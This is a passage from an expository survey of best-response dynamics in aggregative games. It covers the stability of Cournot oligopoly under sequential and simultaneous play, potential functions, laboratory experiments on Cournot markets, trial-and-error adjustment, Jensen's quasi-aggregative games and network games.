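The condition on turns is necessary. If firms 1 and 2 alternate while firm 3 stays at zero, their outputs approach 4 each. Each of the infinitely many moves is a proper improvement, but $(4,4,0)$ is not an equilibrium, because firm 3's best response is 2. Kukushkin reported in 2005 that he had neither a proof nor a counterexample for the statement that, with more than two players, every infinite path repeatedly comes close to an equilibrium. The statement makes sense only if it excludes paths like the one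 above, where firm 3 never moves. The question is settled for responses of bounded steepness when players take regular turns, but orders in which the waiting times grow without limit require a separate argument.

Jumps in best responses cause another problem. Kukushkin (2015), in *Cournot tâtonnement in aggregative games with monotone best responses*, describes two players with strategies between 0 and 2. Each responds to a rival's strategy $x$ with $x/2 + 1/2$ if $x$ is below 1, and with $x/2 + 1$ otherwise. If both start at zero and take turns, they move to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and on towards $(1,1)$. But the best response to 1 is 1.5, so $(1,1)$ is not an equilibrium, and the only equilibrium is $(2,2)$. Players who could complete infinitely many steps would reach $(1,1)$ and continue from there to $(2,2)$. Kukushkin proves convergence in this extended sense for responses with jumps, but actual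 players would keep approaching $(1,1)$ without reaching it. The problem disappears if players can choose only from a finite grid, however fine.

### The stable range when players take turns

The potential also gives an exact test for local stability. Take a symmetric equilibrium with $N$ players and a best-response slope of $b$, and let $d_i$ be player $i$'s deviation. Consider

$$V(d) = \tfrac12 \sum_i d_i^2 - b \sum_{i<j} d_i d_j.$$

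If $b$ is negative, then near the equilibrium $V$ is proportional to the amount by which the potential falls short of its equilibrium value. With the others held fixed, player $i$ minimises $V$ by choosing $d_i = b\sum_{j\neq i} d_j$, which is her best response. Each such move lowers $V$ by half the square of the change in $d_i$.

A round of moves is one step of the Gauss–Seidel method from numerical analysis, applied to a symmetric matrix with ones on the diagonal and $-b$ elsewhere. The process converges from every starting point exactly when this matrix is positive definite, meaning that $V$ is positive for every nonzero pattern of deviations. In that case, $V$ falls toward zero and play returns to equilibrium. If $V$ is negative for some pattern, play that starts there cannot return, because $V$ would have to rise to zero. If $V$ is never negative but is zero for some nonzero pattern,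 that pattern does not change.

It remains to find the slopes for which this holds. Any pattern of deviations is a combination of an equal deviation by everybody and deviations that sum to zero, and $V$ can be calculated for each part separately. If everybody deviates by one unit,

$$V = \frac{N}{2}\,\big(1 - (N-1)\,b\big).$$

If the deviations sum to zero,

$$V = \frac{1+b}{2} \sum_i d_i^2.$$

Both are positive exactly when

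$$-1 < b < \frac{1}{N-1}.$$

The simultaneous process has the same upper limit but a lower limit of $-1/(N-1)$. Taking turns therefore leaves the stable range unchanged for complements and widens it for substitutes. Continuous adjustment has the same stable range as taking turns.

The speed of convergence is also easy to calculate for the linear Cournot market. When $N$ firms move in a fixed rotation, each new deviation is minus half the sum of the previous $N-1$ deviations. In the three-firm example, the deviations are $3, 0, -1.5, 0.75, 0.375$ and $-0.5625$. The last column below gives the average factor by which a full round eventually shrinks them.

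| Players | Stable slopes, simultaneous | Stable slopes, in turn | Factor per round, linear Cournot market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1 to 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 4 | −0.33 to 0.33 | −1 to 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 6 | −0.2 to 0.2 | −1 to 0.2 | 0.61 |
| 10 | −0.11 to 0.11 | −1 to 0.11 | 0.78 |

Adding firms slows the process but does not make it unstable. With three firms, a deviation shrinks to one per cent of its initial size in between four and five rounds. With ten firms, this takes about 19 rounds, or 190 single moves.

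The same reasoning applies when players have different slopes. Dividing each player's equation by her own slope makes the matrix symmetric again. With complements, the matrix is positive definite exactly when $\sum_j b_j/(1+b_j)$ is below 1, which is also the exact condition for stability under simultaneous play. With substitutes, the matrix is positive definite if every slope is above $-1$.

If slopes are below $-1$, the potential still exists, but the symmetric equilibrium is no longer a local maximum of it. Suppose two firms face the price $12 - Q$, and each has a marginal cost that starts at 8 and falls by 1.2 with every unit, up to a capacity of 5. The best response is $(4 - Q_{-i})/0.8$, with a slope of $-1.25$, and the symmetric equilibrium is 2.22 units each. If firm 2 starts at 2, firm 1 moves to 2.5, then firm 2 to 1.88 and firm 1 to 2.66. Firm 2 keeps reducing its output until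 it leaves the market, and firm 1 becomes a monopolist producing 5 units. The potential is 8.9 at the symmetric equilibrium and 10 at $(5,0)$ and $(0,5)$. Play converges to an equilibrium, as the general theorems imply, but which one it reaches depends on where it starts and who moves first.

### Simultaneous moves in games with a potential

A potential does not guarantee that the simultaneous process converges, as the example of the three Cournot firms shows. Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, study how often it converges when the potential's value is drawn independently at random for each combination of strategies. They prove that with two players and enough strategies, play almost always ends in a cycle of length two, and reaches it within 16 periods with a probability of at least 99 per cent. In their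 simulations with three or more players, play instead reached an equilibrium quickly, with a probability that approached 1 as they added strategies.

This looks like the reverse of the Cournot results, where two firms converge and three do not. With two players, player 1's choice this period depends on player 2's last choice, which depends on player 1's choice the period before, so simultaneous play consists of two separate turn-taking paths. Each path climbs the potential and ends at an equilibrium. A random game with many strategies has many equilibria, and the two paths usually end at different ones. Play then alternates between two strategy profiles, each combining one player's strategy from one equilibrium with the other player's strategy from the other equilibrium.

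The duopoly with falling marginal costs does the same. If both firms start at zero and move simultaneously, both jump to 5, then drop to zero, and so on. Each firm alternates between its strategies in the two equilibria, $(5,0)$ and $(0,5)$. The linear duopoly has only one equilibrium, so both paths lead to it.

With three or more players the paths no longer separate. Random games also lack the common response found in Cournot markets, where all firms react to the same total and overshoot together. Neighbouring strategies in a random game have unrelated values, so there is no common direction in which to overshoot. The simulations are therefore weak evidence that simultaneous play is stable in aggregative games.

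### All responses in one direction

The potentials above assume that all responses fall or that all rise. If player 1 wants to match player 2's choice of 0 or 1, and player 2 wants to differ, one response rises and the other falls. Players who respond in turn then repeat a cycle of four moves and never reach an equilibrium. Ewerhart (2017) shows that some such restriction is necessary for a stricter kind of potential, which must rise whenever any change by a player increases her payoff. In a smooth game with a potential of this kind, any two players' actions must be mutual complements or mutual substitutes at every equilibrium inside the strategy intervals.

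A best-response potential has to agree with the payoffs only about the best choice, so it can exist in some games where responses rise and then fall. The contest in which all players value the prize equally at $V$ is an example. As long as a player's rivals spend something, her marginal payoff has the same sign as $Q_{-i} - Q^2/V$, which is the derivative of

$$P(x) = \sum_{i<j} x_i x_j - \frac{Q^3}{3V}$$

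with respect to her own spending. If two players compete for a prize of 100 and player 2 starts by spending 64, the next moves are 16, 24 and 24.99, close to the equilibrium of 25 each. When players value the prize differently, this formula no longer works, because the players' derivatives do not fit together into one function. Convergence in games with mixed directions therefore calls for other arguments. Jensen's 2010 extension of the potential goes a different way: it keeps responses that all run in one direction and replaces the common sum by more general aggregates.

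## 1998 to 2018: adjustment by trial and error, in theory and in the laboratory

The standard criticism of best-response dynamics is that each player expects her rivals to repeat their last actions. This criticism is strongest when play diverges. When four Cournot firms adjust simultaneously, each firm's forecast error grows every period, and it is hard to believe that real managers would keep forecasting this way. Some economists therefore ran laboratory experiments to see how people adjust in such markets, while others looked for adjustment rules that require no forecast.

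### Two firms in the laboratory

Cox and Walker (1998), in *Learning to play Cournot duopoly strategies*, ran repeated duopolies with constant and with falling marginal costs. They used both fixed pairs and random matching, according to *Experiments on Cournot Competition*, a page of EconPort's online handbook. In one type of duopoly, the best responses cross at a stable equilibrium inside the range of outputs. In the other, the interior equilibrium is unstable and there are two more equilibria at the boundary, as in the previous section's duopoly with falling marginal costs.

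In the first type, most subjects chose the equilibrium outputs after a few periods, and any deviations were very small. In the second type, they almost never played the unstable equilibrium. Both results agree with the theory. But subjects seldom played the boundary equilibria either, and Cox and Walker found that the learning models failed to predict play away from equilibrium. Boundary equilibria may have been rare partly because they require the two firms to settle which will be large, and strangers have little basis for deciding that.

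### Four and five firms

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2002), in *Stability of the Cournot Process*, tested a market where the simultaneous process should fail to converge. Four firms faced a price of $100 - Q$ and a cost of 1 per unit for 40 periods. In equilibrium each firm produces 19.8, for a total of 79.2. Under simultaneous best responses, total output should end up alternating between 0 and 198, four times the monopoly output.

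The design made best responses easy to find. The 48 subjects knew the demand and cost functions, learned the others' total after each period, and had a calculator with a button that showed the most profitable reply to any such total. On average, they used the calculator in two periods out of three.

In six of the twelve markets, subjects could change their output every period. In the other six, each subject had to keep her old output with a probability of one third each period. This inertia should stabilise the market. A firm that plays best responses then moves, on average, two thirds of the way to its best response, and with four firms the damped process converges if the step is below 0.8. Huck and colleagues had also proved in 1999 that play with inertia reaches the equilibrium, because chance eventually lets the firms move one at a time for long enough to get there.

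Output did not diverge in either kind of market. Over the last 20 periods, total output averaged 84.0 without inertia and 82.6 with it, both slightly above the equilibrium. Individual outputs were most often around 19.8. Total output also became steadier. Its standard deviation over time fell from 13.6 in the first half to 8.2 in the second without inertia, and from 16.4 to 10.0 with it. Six markets of each kind may be too few to detect a small difference between them, but they are enough to detect swings between 0 and 198.

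In *Adaptation and convergence of behavior in repeated experimental Cournot games*, Rassenti and colleagues (2000) had earlier studied markets with five sellers and an equilibrium that is unstable under simultaneous best responses. Each seller had only private information. Total output was again a little above the equilibrium on average, but it kept varying over time, and individual sellers did not settle at their equilibrium outputs. Huck and colleagues suggest that large cost differences between the sellers may explain this. Rassenti and colleagues had no comparison market with a stable equilibrium, so we can't tell from their result whether the instability itself kept individual outputs moving.

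### Partial steps, imitation and averaging

The imposed inertia cannot explain why the four-firm markets were stable, because the markets without it were stable too. Huck and colleagues therefore compared the best response to last period's outputs with two other rules. Under fictitious play, a firm responds to the average of its rivals' total output over all past periods. This partly answers the objection about forecasts, since a long average changes little from one period to the next. According to Dindoš and Mezzetti, Thorlund-Petersen proved in 1990 that such averaging makes Cournot play converge for any number of firms under conditions like Hahn's. Under the third rule, a firm copies the average output of the others.

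For the markets without inertia, the table gives the percentage of choices that went in each direction, relative to the output each rule prescribes.

| Rule | Moved away from it | Stayed put or went less than 80% of the way | Came within 20% of the full move | Overshot by more than 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to last period | 21.5 | 52.0 | 13.9 | 12.6 |
| Fictitious play | 49.7 | 22.5 | 8.9 | 18.8 |
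| Copying the average | 35.3 | 46.3 | 5.4 | 13.0 |

Only about 5 per cent of choices were exact best responses to the last period. Fictitious play predicts individual choices even less well, because half of them went in the opposite direction to its prediction. But it predicts the behaviour of total output quite well, including the fast convergence and the low correlation between one period's total and the next. Data on totals alone could therefore have supported fictitious play, even though hardly anybody followed it.

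In a regression on the same markets, subjects moved 0.43 of the way towards their best response and another 0.32 of the way towards the others' average. The weight on fictitious play was close to zero. Huck and colleagues conclude that people mix best responses with imitation.

Adding up this mixed rule over the four firms shows which part stabilises the market. Let $s$ be the weight on the best response. The averages that the four firms copy add up to total output itself, so imitation has no effect on the total. Each period multiplies the total's deviation from equilibrium by

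$$1 - \tfrac52\,s,$$

which is the factor for the damped process with four firms. With $s = 0.43$ it is about $-0.07$, close to the measured correlation of $-0.04$ between successive totals. In the markets with inertia, the weight was 0.26 whenever subjects could move, which gives a factor of 0.56 against a measured correlation of 0.39.

The total is stable because subjects go less than 0.8 of the way to their best response. Imitation makes the firms' outputs converge faster. At the estimated weights, the differences between them shrink to 0.37 of their size each period, compared with 0.79 if subjects did not imitate.

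Partial steps towards the best response also explain why instability mattered for Cox and Walker's duopolies but not here. Four Cournot firms diverge because they overshoot, and smaller steps prevent this. When two firms have best-response slopes below $-1$, their outputs move apart, and smaller steps only slow the process.

Not everybody has to be equally cautious. Szidarovszky, Smith and Rassenti, in *Cournot Models*, derive the exact condition when each firm $i$ has its own step $s_i$. For linear demand and constant marginal costs it is

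$$\sum_i \frac{s_i}{4 - s_i} < 1.$$

A firm that moves all the way to its best response adds one third to the sum. In a market of four firms, if two do this, the market can still settle as long as each of the other two moves less than 0.57 of the way. If three do, the sum reaches 1 and the market cannot settle, even if the fourth never moves.

### What subjects can see and how long they play

In laboratory experiments, subjects have played closer to the Nash equilibrium when they knew less about their rivals. Szidarovszky and colleagues recall that Fouraker and Siegel's early experiments had found the Cournot prediction more reliable when subjects did not know their rivals' payoffs. In their 1999 experiment, which EconPort summarises, Huck, Normann and Oechssler varied what four firms could see over 40 periods. Subjects who knew demand, costs and total output moved towards the Nash equilibrium.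 When they could also see each rival's output and profit, they moved towards the competitive outcome, where the price equals marginal cost. As long as the price is above a common marginal cost, the firm with the largest output earns the most, so copying the most successful firm raises output.

In *What Do You Want To Know?*, Bigoni recorded which information subjects looked up before they chose. Subjects learned mainly by best-responding, but they also imitated when they looked at individual rivals' strategies.

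In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2012) showed subjects only everyone's outputs and profits, not the payoff function. Within 50 periods, duopolies and triopolies came close to the competitive price. But the experiment ran for 1,200 periods of four seconds each, and outputs later fell below the Nash level towards collusion. This result is a serious limit on best-response models, because in them a firm whose rivals restrict output always has a reason to produce more.

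Other experiments have found more collusion in markets with fewer firms. In *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021) varied the number of firms while keeping the incentives to collude constant, and found that the number had no direct effect on average output or profit.

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2020), in *An Experimental Investigation of Price Dispersion and Cycles*, tested stability in a market where firms set prices and the equilibrium is a distribution of prices. Observed prices were close to the equilibrium distribution when adaptive models predicted stability, and skewed upwards when the models predicted instability.

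### Keeping a change that pays

Dindoš and Mezzetti study a rule that requires much less of players than best response does. In each period, one randomly chosen player tries a strategy drawn at random from her interval. If it gives her a higher payoff than her current strategy, she keeps it; otherwise she returns to the current one. Every part of the interval must have a positive probability of being drawn. She doesn't need to know her own payoff function or what her rivals are doing, so the objection about forecasts is much weaker here.

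When the two firms without costs face a price of $12 - Q$ and firm 2 produces 4, the best response of firm 1 is 4. Its profit falls equally fast on either side of 4, so if it currently produces 6, it will accept any output between 2 and 6. It may overshoot its best response, but it never ends up further from that response than before.

The proof that play converges starts with a deterministic process in continuous time, in which each player moves towards her backward response:

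$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = R_i(Q) - x_i.$$

Dindoš and Mezzetti assume, as before, that a player's marginal payoff falls in her own strategy at a fixed total. Her backward response and her best response then lie on the same side of her current strategy, so she always moves in a direction that pays. Adding up the equations gives

$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = \sum_i R_i(Q) - Q.$$

This equation contains only the total, so the direction in which the total moves depends only on its current value. The total cannot rise through a value and later fall back through it, so it only rises or only falls, and because it is bounded, it settles. The backward responses then settle too, and so do the players' strategies. For the two firms, the equation is $dQ/dt = 24 - 3Q$, which leads to the equilibrium total of 8 from any start. The iteration $Q^{t+1} = 24 - 2Q^t$ uses the same backward responses but diverges because it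 takes whole steps.

The adjusted process converges from every starting point for any number of players. Dindoš and Mezzetti report that al-Nowaihi and Levine had established global convergence of the ordinary continuous-time process in Cournot markets only for up to five firms, and had rejected Hahn's and Okuguchi's claim that it holds for any number.

The next step replaces the smooth path with many small moves by one player at a time, each of which raises the mover's payoff. Random sampling has a positive chance of following such a sequence closely. If it fails, there is another chance from wherever play has gone, so play eventually comes near an equilibrium with probability one. Some smooth paths lead to an unstable equilibrium, but Dindoš and Mezzetti prove that a small deviation is enough to leave them in almost all games in their class.

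Play must then stay near the equilibrium, and whether it does depends on the slopes. If they are all negative there, or all positive with $\sum_i b_i/(1+b_i)$ below 1, the previous section's potential has a peak at the equilibrium. Close to equilibrium, a player adjusting by trial and error accepts the strategies between her current one and its mirror image on the other side of her best response. The potential has the same value at both ends of this range and is higher in between, so every accepted move raises it. Play that starts close enough to the equilibrium therefore stays near it and converges to it.

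Borderline cases aside, play therefore converges to some equilibrium with probability one if, at each equilibrium that is stable under the adjusted process, all the slopes have the same sign. Best responses may change direction elsewhere. Actions may be complements at one equilibrium and substitutes at another, because the potential has to be valid only near each equilibrium separately.

### Slopes of opposite sign

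Dindoš and Mezzetti also construct a game with two players in which the rule fails. Each chooses a number between $-2$ and 2, and her payoff falls with the distance from her best response. Near zero, the best responses are

$$B_1(x_2) = -\beta_1 x_2, \qquad B_2(x_1) = \beta_2 x_1,$$

with both constants positive. Player 2 wants to move in the same direction as player 1, and player 1 wants to move in the opposite direction from player 2. The only equilibrium is $(0,0)$. The theorem is that for any $\beta_1$, play does not converge to it if $\beta_2$ is large enough.

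To see how play can escape, let $\beta_1 = 0.5$ and $\beta_2 = 10$, and start at $(0.01, 0)$. Player 2's best response is 0.1, so she accepts any draw between 0 and 0.2. Suppose she draws 0.15. Player 1's best response is now $-0.075$, so she accepts any draw between 0.01 and $-0.16$. If she draws $-0.1$, player 2's best response becomes $-1$. If player 2 then draws $-1$, play is a hundred times as far from equilibrium as it was at the start. Each move raises the mover's own payoff but gives the other player a reason to move further away.

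A simplified version of the game shows roughly how steep the responses must be. Suppose player 2 gets so many more turns than player 1 that she is always at her best response when player 1 draws. Write $p = \beta_1\beta_2$ and $m = 2p + 1$. Player 1's best response is then $-p\,x_1$, and she accepts every point between $x_1$ and $-m\,x_1$ with equal probability. The logarithm of her distance from zero changes on average by

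$$\frac{m \ln m - m - 1}{m + 1}$$

per accepted move. This is positive if $p$ is above about 1.3, so play then drifts away from the equilibrium. If the players take turns with exact best responses, play diverges when $p$ is above 1.

Dindoš and Mezzetti's proof assumes that $\beta_2$ is above 65,537. It treats play as equally likely to be anywhere on a square around the equilibrium, which the process does not ensure, so this number is weak evidence of where the threshold lies. Play keeps coming close to the equilibrium and moving away again, and Dindoš and Mezzetti conclude that it visits every region of the strategy square infinitely often. In a related model from 1999, Gale and Rosenthal had one player experiment while the other gradually imitated her. Play left the neighbourhood of the equilibrium if the experimenter's best response sloped downward steeply enough, and converged if it sloped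 upward.

There is some evidence that people also find such games difficult. Chen and Gazzale (2004), in *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria?*, studied a game in which two players each name a price between 0 and 40, and both name 16 in equilibrium. Player 1's best response is to match player 2, so the slope of her best response is 1. Chen and Gazzale varied a penalty for player 2 to set the slope of player 2's best response at $-0.5$, $-0.03$, 0 or 0.25 without moving the equilibrium. Subjects played 60 rounds, each with a new randomly chosen partner.

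Play converged significantly less well with a slope of $-0.5$ than with the others. Zero and positive slopes did not significantly improve convergence over $-0.03$. The equilibrium is stable under simultaneous best responses in all four cases, since the product of the slopes is never below $-0.5$. The local stability test therefore did not predict the poorer convergence at $-0.5$.

### Why a finite grid restores convergence

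If the players can choose only from a sufficiently fine finite grid that includes the equilibrium strategies, trial and error reaches an equilibrium even when the slopes have opposite signs. These games may contain cycles of improvements, unlike the finite games in which best responses cannot cycle. But Dindoš and Mezzetti prove that, in almost all aggregative games, some finite sequence of improvements leads from any starting point to an equilibrium. On a finite grid, each step of such a sequence has a positive probability, so play eventually completes one. It then stays at the equilibrium, because no draw can improve anybody's payoff.

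With a continuum of strategies, by contrast, players can have no chance of drawing exactly zero, and coming close is not enough in the game above because later moves lead away again. On a grid, play reaches the equilibrium only when a player draws exactly zero. With a spacing of 0.01, each player has 401 strategies. For the last move into the equilibrium, the right player must be selected, with a probability of one half, and must then draw zero, with a probability of 1 in 401. The average wait from any other point is therefore at least 802 periods. With a spacing of 0.001 it is at least 8,002, and it grows without bound as the grid becomes finer.

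Play can take just as long to reach the equilibrium exactly when the slopes have the same sign, but it stays nearby in the meantime. If the slopes have opposite signs and responses are steep, play may be far from the equilibrium for most of that time. Convergence on a fine grid is therefore a weak guarantee for such games.

### Many players with little influence

Large groups can converge faster if an approximate equilibrium is enough. In *Fast convergence of best-reply dynamics in aggregative games*, Babichenko (2018) considers games with many players who each have little influence on the others. He constructs a best-response process that reaches an approximate equilibrium in a number of steps of order $n \log n$, and this bound is tight. For a thousand players, $n \log n$ is about 7,000, or seven steps per player. If players are picked at random to move, it takes about that many draws for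 everyone to get a turn.

The bound also depends on how close to equilibrium play has to come. As *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (2025) states the result for continuous strategies, the number of steps is of order

$$\frac{n \log n}{\varepsilon^2},$$

after which no player can gain more than a constant times $\lambda\varepsilon$ by changing her strategy. Here $\lambda$ measures how steeply payoffs can change. Halving the permitted gain therefore makes the bound four times as large.

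It helps if each player has little influence on the aggregate, because taking the aggregate as given is then nearly as good as a best response, as *Privacy and Truthful Equilibrium Selection for Aggregative Games* (2014) notes for a similar setting. The aggregate then almost follows an equation of its own, as in Dindoš and Mezzetti's proof. This suggests why large groups can settle even if their members respond in different directions.

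Play may leave the approximate equilibria, but only rarely, and the share of time it spends away from them in the long run shrinks exponentially as players are added. Babichenko (2013), in *Best-reply dynamics in large binary-choice anonymous games*, had proved both properties for games in which each player has two options and cares only about how many others choose each.

Closer approximations to equilibrium may take much longer to find. *Approximate Nash equilibria in large nonconvex aggregative games* gives an algorithm for games in which strategy sets and costs need not be convex, so best responses may jump. With $n$ players, the most that any player could gain by deviating alone from the algorithm's solution shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and the algorithm needs at most on the order of $n^3$ iterations. Each iteration penalises moves far from the current strategy, so players adjust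 more cautiously than they would under pure best response.

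## 2005 to 2026: aggregates other than a common sum, including networks

In the games discussed so far, a player's best response depends on the plain sum of her rivals' strategies. In many applications it depends on something else. A firm may respond more to close competitors than to distant ones, a team's success may depend on the product of its members' efforts, and a household may hear only its neighbours' music. Many results about best-response play also hold in these games, provided influence between players is mutual.

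### Changing the variable

Some aggregates become sums when strategies are rescaled. If each player responds to $\sum_{j \neq i} h_j(x_j)$, where every $h_j$ is increasing, then $y_j = h_j(x_j)$ can serve as player $j$'s strategy, and the game is aggregative in the new strategies. This covers weighted sums, and also products of positive numbers, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The change of variables preserves the paths of simultaneous and sequential best-response play, but usually not those of partial adjustment, because moving halfway to a best response in $y$ is usually not moving halfway in $x$.

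Suppose three engineers each build one part of a machine, and part $i$ works with probability $x_i$. The machine needs all three parts, and if it works, each engineer earns 0.5:

$$u_i = \tfrac12\,x_1 x_2 x_3 - \tfrac14\,x_i^4.$$

Each engineer's best response is the cube root of half the product of the other two probabilities. A one per cent rise in that product raises her best response by a third of one per cent, so the slope in logarithms is $\tfrac13$. This is below the three-player limit of $\tfrac12$ for the simultaneous process, so the equilibrium at 0.5 each is locally stable. If all three start at 0.25, they each move to 0.31, then 0.37, then 0.41. The game has a second equilibrium in which nobody makes any effort, but the logarithmic slope cannot be used there because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

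### Jensen's quasi-aggregative games

Martin Jensen, in *Aggregative games and best-reply potentials* (2010), extended the potential to aggregates that no change of variable turns into a sum. In his games, the rivals' strategies affect player $i$'s choice only through one number, $\sigma_i(x_{-i})$, where $x_{-i}$ is the list of the rivals' strategies. The interaction function $\sigma_i$ may differ from player to player. The game is quasi-aggregative if a single function $g$ of all strategies satisfies

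$$g(x) = F_i\big(\sigma_i(x_{-i}),\, x_i\big) + v_i(x_{-i})$$

for every player. $F_i$ is player $i$'s shift function, and $v_i$ can be any continuous function of the rivals' strategies.

With the ordinary sum and strategic substitutes, one can take $\sigma_i = -Q_{-i}$, $F_i = \sigma_i x_i$ and $g = -\sum_{i<j} x_i x_j$. Three other cases work as follows:

| Aggregate | $\sigma_i$ | $F_i$ | $g$ |
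|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the rivals' strategies | $Q_{-i}/(n-1)$ | $(n-1)\,\sigma_i x_i$ | $\sum_{i<j} x_i x_j$ |
| Product of all strategies | product of the rivals' strategies | $\sigma_i x_i$ | product of all strategies |
| Variance, when players dislike it | $Q_{-i}$ | $\frac{2}{n^2}\,\sigma_i x_i - \frac{n-1}{n^2}\,x_i^2$ | minus the variance |

The product no longer requires positive strategies. The term $v_i$ is useful for the variance. Suppose each player's payoff is a function of her own strategy minus a constant times the variance of everyone's strategies. The variance contains the squares of her rivals' strategies, but she cannot influence those terms, so they belong in $v_i$ and her best response depends only on the sum of her rivals' strategies. This would fail if her payoff were, for example, her own strategy multiplied by the variance, because her rivals' squares would then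 affect how much she gains by increasing her strategy.

Jensen's first theorem has two main assumptions. First, best responses must rise with $\sigma_i$, so that every best response to a higher value is at least as large as every best response to a lower one. Second, $F_i$ must have strictly increasing differences, meaning that an increase in $x_i$ adds more to $F_i$ when $\sigma_i$ is higher. The theorem also requires that strategy sets be closed and bounded, and that when $\sigma_i$ and the best responses to it converge, the limiting response be a best response to the limiting $\sigma_i$. The game then has a best-response potential, and therefore an equilibrium. Jensen wrote the theorem for falling responses, but changing the sign of $\sigma_i$ gives the version for rising ones.

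The potential is easiest to see when responses are continuous and strictly rising. Let $F_{i,x}$ be the derivative of $F_i$ with respect to $x_i$, and let $B_i^{-1}(t)$ be the value of $\sigma_i$ to which $t$ is the best response. Define

$$P(x) = g(x) - \sum_i \int_0^{x_i} F_{i,x}\big(B_i^{-1}(t),\, t\big)\,dt.$$

If only player $i$ moves, $v_i$ stays constant and $P$ changes at the rate

$$F_{i,x}\big(\sigma_i,\, x_i\big) - F_{i,x}\big(B_i^{-1}(x_i),\, x_i\big).$$

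Because $F_i$ has increasing differences, this rate is positive below the best response and negative above it, as with the potential for sums in the section on turn-taking. When $F_i = \sigma_i x_i$, the two potentials are the same.

By the second theorem, the sequential process then converges to the set of equilibria if players don't keep moving between tied best responses. Such moves leave $P$ unchanged, so they could go on forever without bringing play closer to an equilibrium. Every player must also get regular turns, as when the aggregate is a sum.

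In 2015 Kukushkin removed the requirement on jumps. In the earlier example of two players whose best responses jump at 1, play approaches $(1,1)$ and would then have to move to $(1.5,1)$. Jensen's function equals 0.5 at both points, so this move does not improve its value. Kukushkin added a second criterion to rank strategies where the function is constant, and proved that no sequence of best-response moves can return to its start.

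His theorem also allows each player to follow a fixed rule for breaking ties, as long as her choice still rises with $\sigma_i$. In the earlier market with six firms, a price of $12 - Q$ and a fixed cost of 4, each active firm in the five-firm equilibrium is indifferent between producing 2 and leaving. If every firm leaves when indifferent, that equilibrium disappears, but another remains, in which four firms produce 2.4 each and two stay out.

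### Mutual influence

The single function $g$ restricts who can influence whom. When everything is smooth, the effect of $x_j$ on $\partial g / \partial x_i$ must equal the effect of $x_i$ on $\partial g / \partial x_j$. This gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 F_i}{\partial \sigma_i\,\partial x_i}\;\frac{\partial \sigma_i}{\partial x_j} \;=\; \frac{\partial^2 F_j}{\partial \sigma_j\,\partial x_j}\;\frac{\partial \sigma_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

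Increasing differences make the first factor on each side positive, except at isolated points, where it may be zero. If player $j$ influences player $i$, player $i$ must influence player $j$ in the same direction, though not necessarily by the same amount.

Kukushkin's three-player game without an equilibrium, described in the section on turn-taking, violates this condition because player 2 influences player 3 but not vice versa. If player 2 were active only when both other players were idle, the game would have an equilibrium in which only player 3 is active.

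Five years before Jensen, Kukushkin had already proved a theorem for a large class of games with mutual influence. In its simplest form, player $i$ responds to her own weighted sum,

$$\sigma_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \alpha_{ji},$$

and her best responses rise with $\sigma_i$. The theorem also covers products of different players' strategies if their coefficients are symmetric in the same way. In all these games, sequential best responses cannot cycle, and with finitely many strategies every path reaches an equilibrium.

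In one of Kukushkin's examples, the owners of neighbouring car parks each decide how much lighting to install. Light from one car park reaches the others and lowers their insurance costs by an amount that depends on distance. The weights are symmetric because distance is the same in both directions, and lighting is a strategic substitute. In another example, people in a block of flats turn up their music to drown out their neighbours', which makes volume a strategic complement.

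Some weights can be positive and others negative, so a game may contain both substitutes and complements. Kukushkin suggests advertising as an example, since a firm might respond to a competitor's campaign by advertising more and to a campaign for a complementary product by advertising less. With three players and no zero weights, one can always rescale or reverse the strategies so that all weights become 1 or all become $-1$, which gives the ordinary sum. With four players there are six weights but only four scales to adjust, so some weighted games cannot be reduced to the ordinary sum in this way.

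Mutual influence in this exact sense is not necessary for convergence. Suppose players respond to the smallest of the others' strategies, as when a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. If the strategies are 1, 2 and 3, the player who chooses 3 responds to the player who chooses 1, who responds to the player who chooses 2. No function $g$ with the required properties seems to exist. Yet Kukushkin had proved in 2003, by a different method, that best responses which rise or fall with the minimum, or with the maximum, cannot cycle either. This remains true if each player responds only to a group of the others, as long as membership is mutual.

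### Networks with mutual links

In a network game, each player responds only to her neighbours. The standard case has linear responses:

$$B_i = \max\Big\{1 - \delta \sum_{j \in N_i} x_j,\; 0\Big\}.$$

Here $N_i$ is the set of player $i$'s neighbours, and $\delta$ measures how well a neighbour's effort replaces her own. If all links are mutual, Kukushkin's theorem applies, and the potential is

$$P(x) = \sum_i x_i - \tfrac12 \sum_i x_i^2 - \delta \sum_{\text{links } ij} x_i x_j.$$

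Let $G$ be the matrix that has a 1 for every pair of neighbours and a 0 elsewhere. Where all players are active, the slope matrix is $-\delta G$. Its spectral radius is $\delta$ times the largest eigenvalue of $G$, $\lambda_{\max}$, so an equilibrium in which everybody is active is stable under the simultaneous process if

$$\delta\,\lambda_{\max} < 1.$$

Because responses are linear, the stability is then global.

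The sequential process depends on the lowest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}$, which is negative. The potential has a strict peak at the equilibrium if $\delta\,|\lambda_{\min}| < 1$. The same condition applies in continuous time. The table shows the values of $\delta$ for which play returns to the equilibrium in which everybody is active.

| Network | $\lambda_{\max}$ | $\lambda_{\min}$ | Stable under simultaneous play | Stable when players take turns |
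|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 1 | −1 | δ below 1 | δ below 1 |
| Triangle | 2 | −1 | δ below 0.5 | δ below 1 |
| Circle of four | 2 | −2 | δ below 0.5 | δ below 0.5 |
| Circle of five | 2 | −1.62 | δ below 0.5 | δ below 0.62 |
| Four players, all linked | 3 | −1 | δ below 0.33 | δ below 1 |

Cournot's linear market is the network in which all firms are linked and $\delta = \tfrac12$, with output measured in units of the monopoly output. The largest eigenvalue is then $n-1$, which gives Theocharis's condition, $(n-1)/2 < 1$. The lowest is $-1$, which is why the market is always stable when firms take turns.

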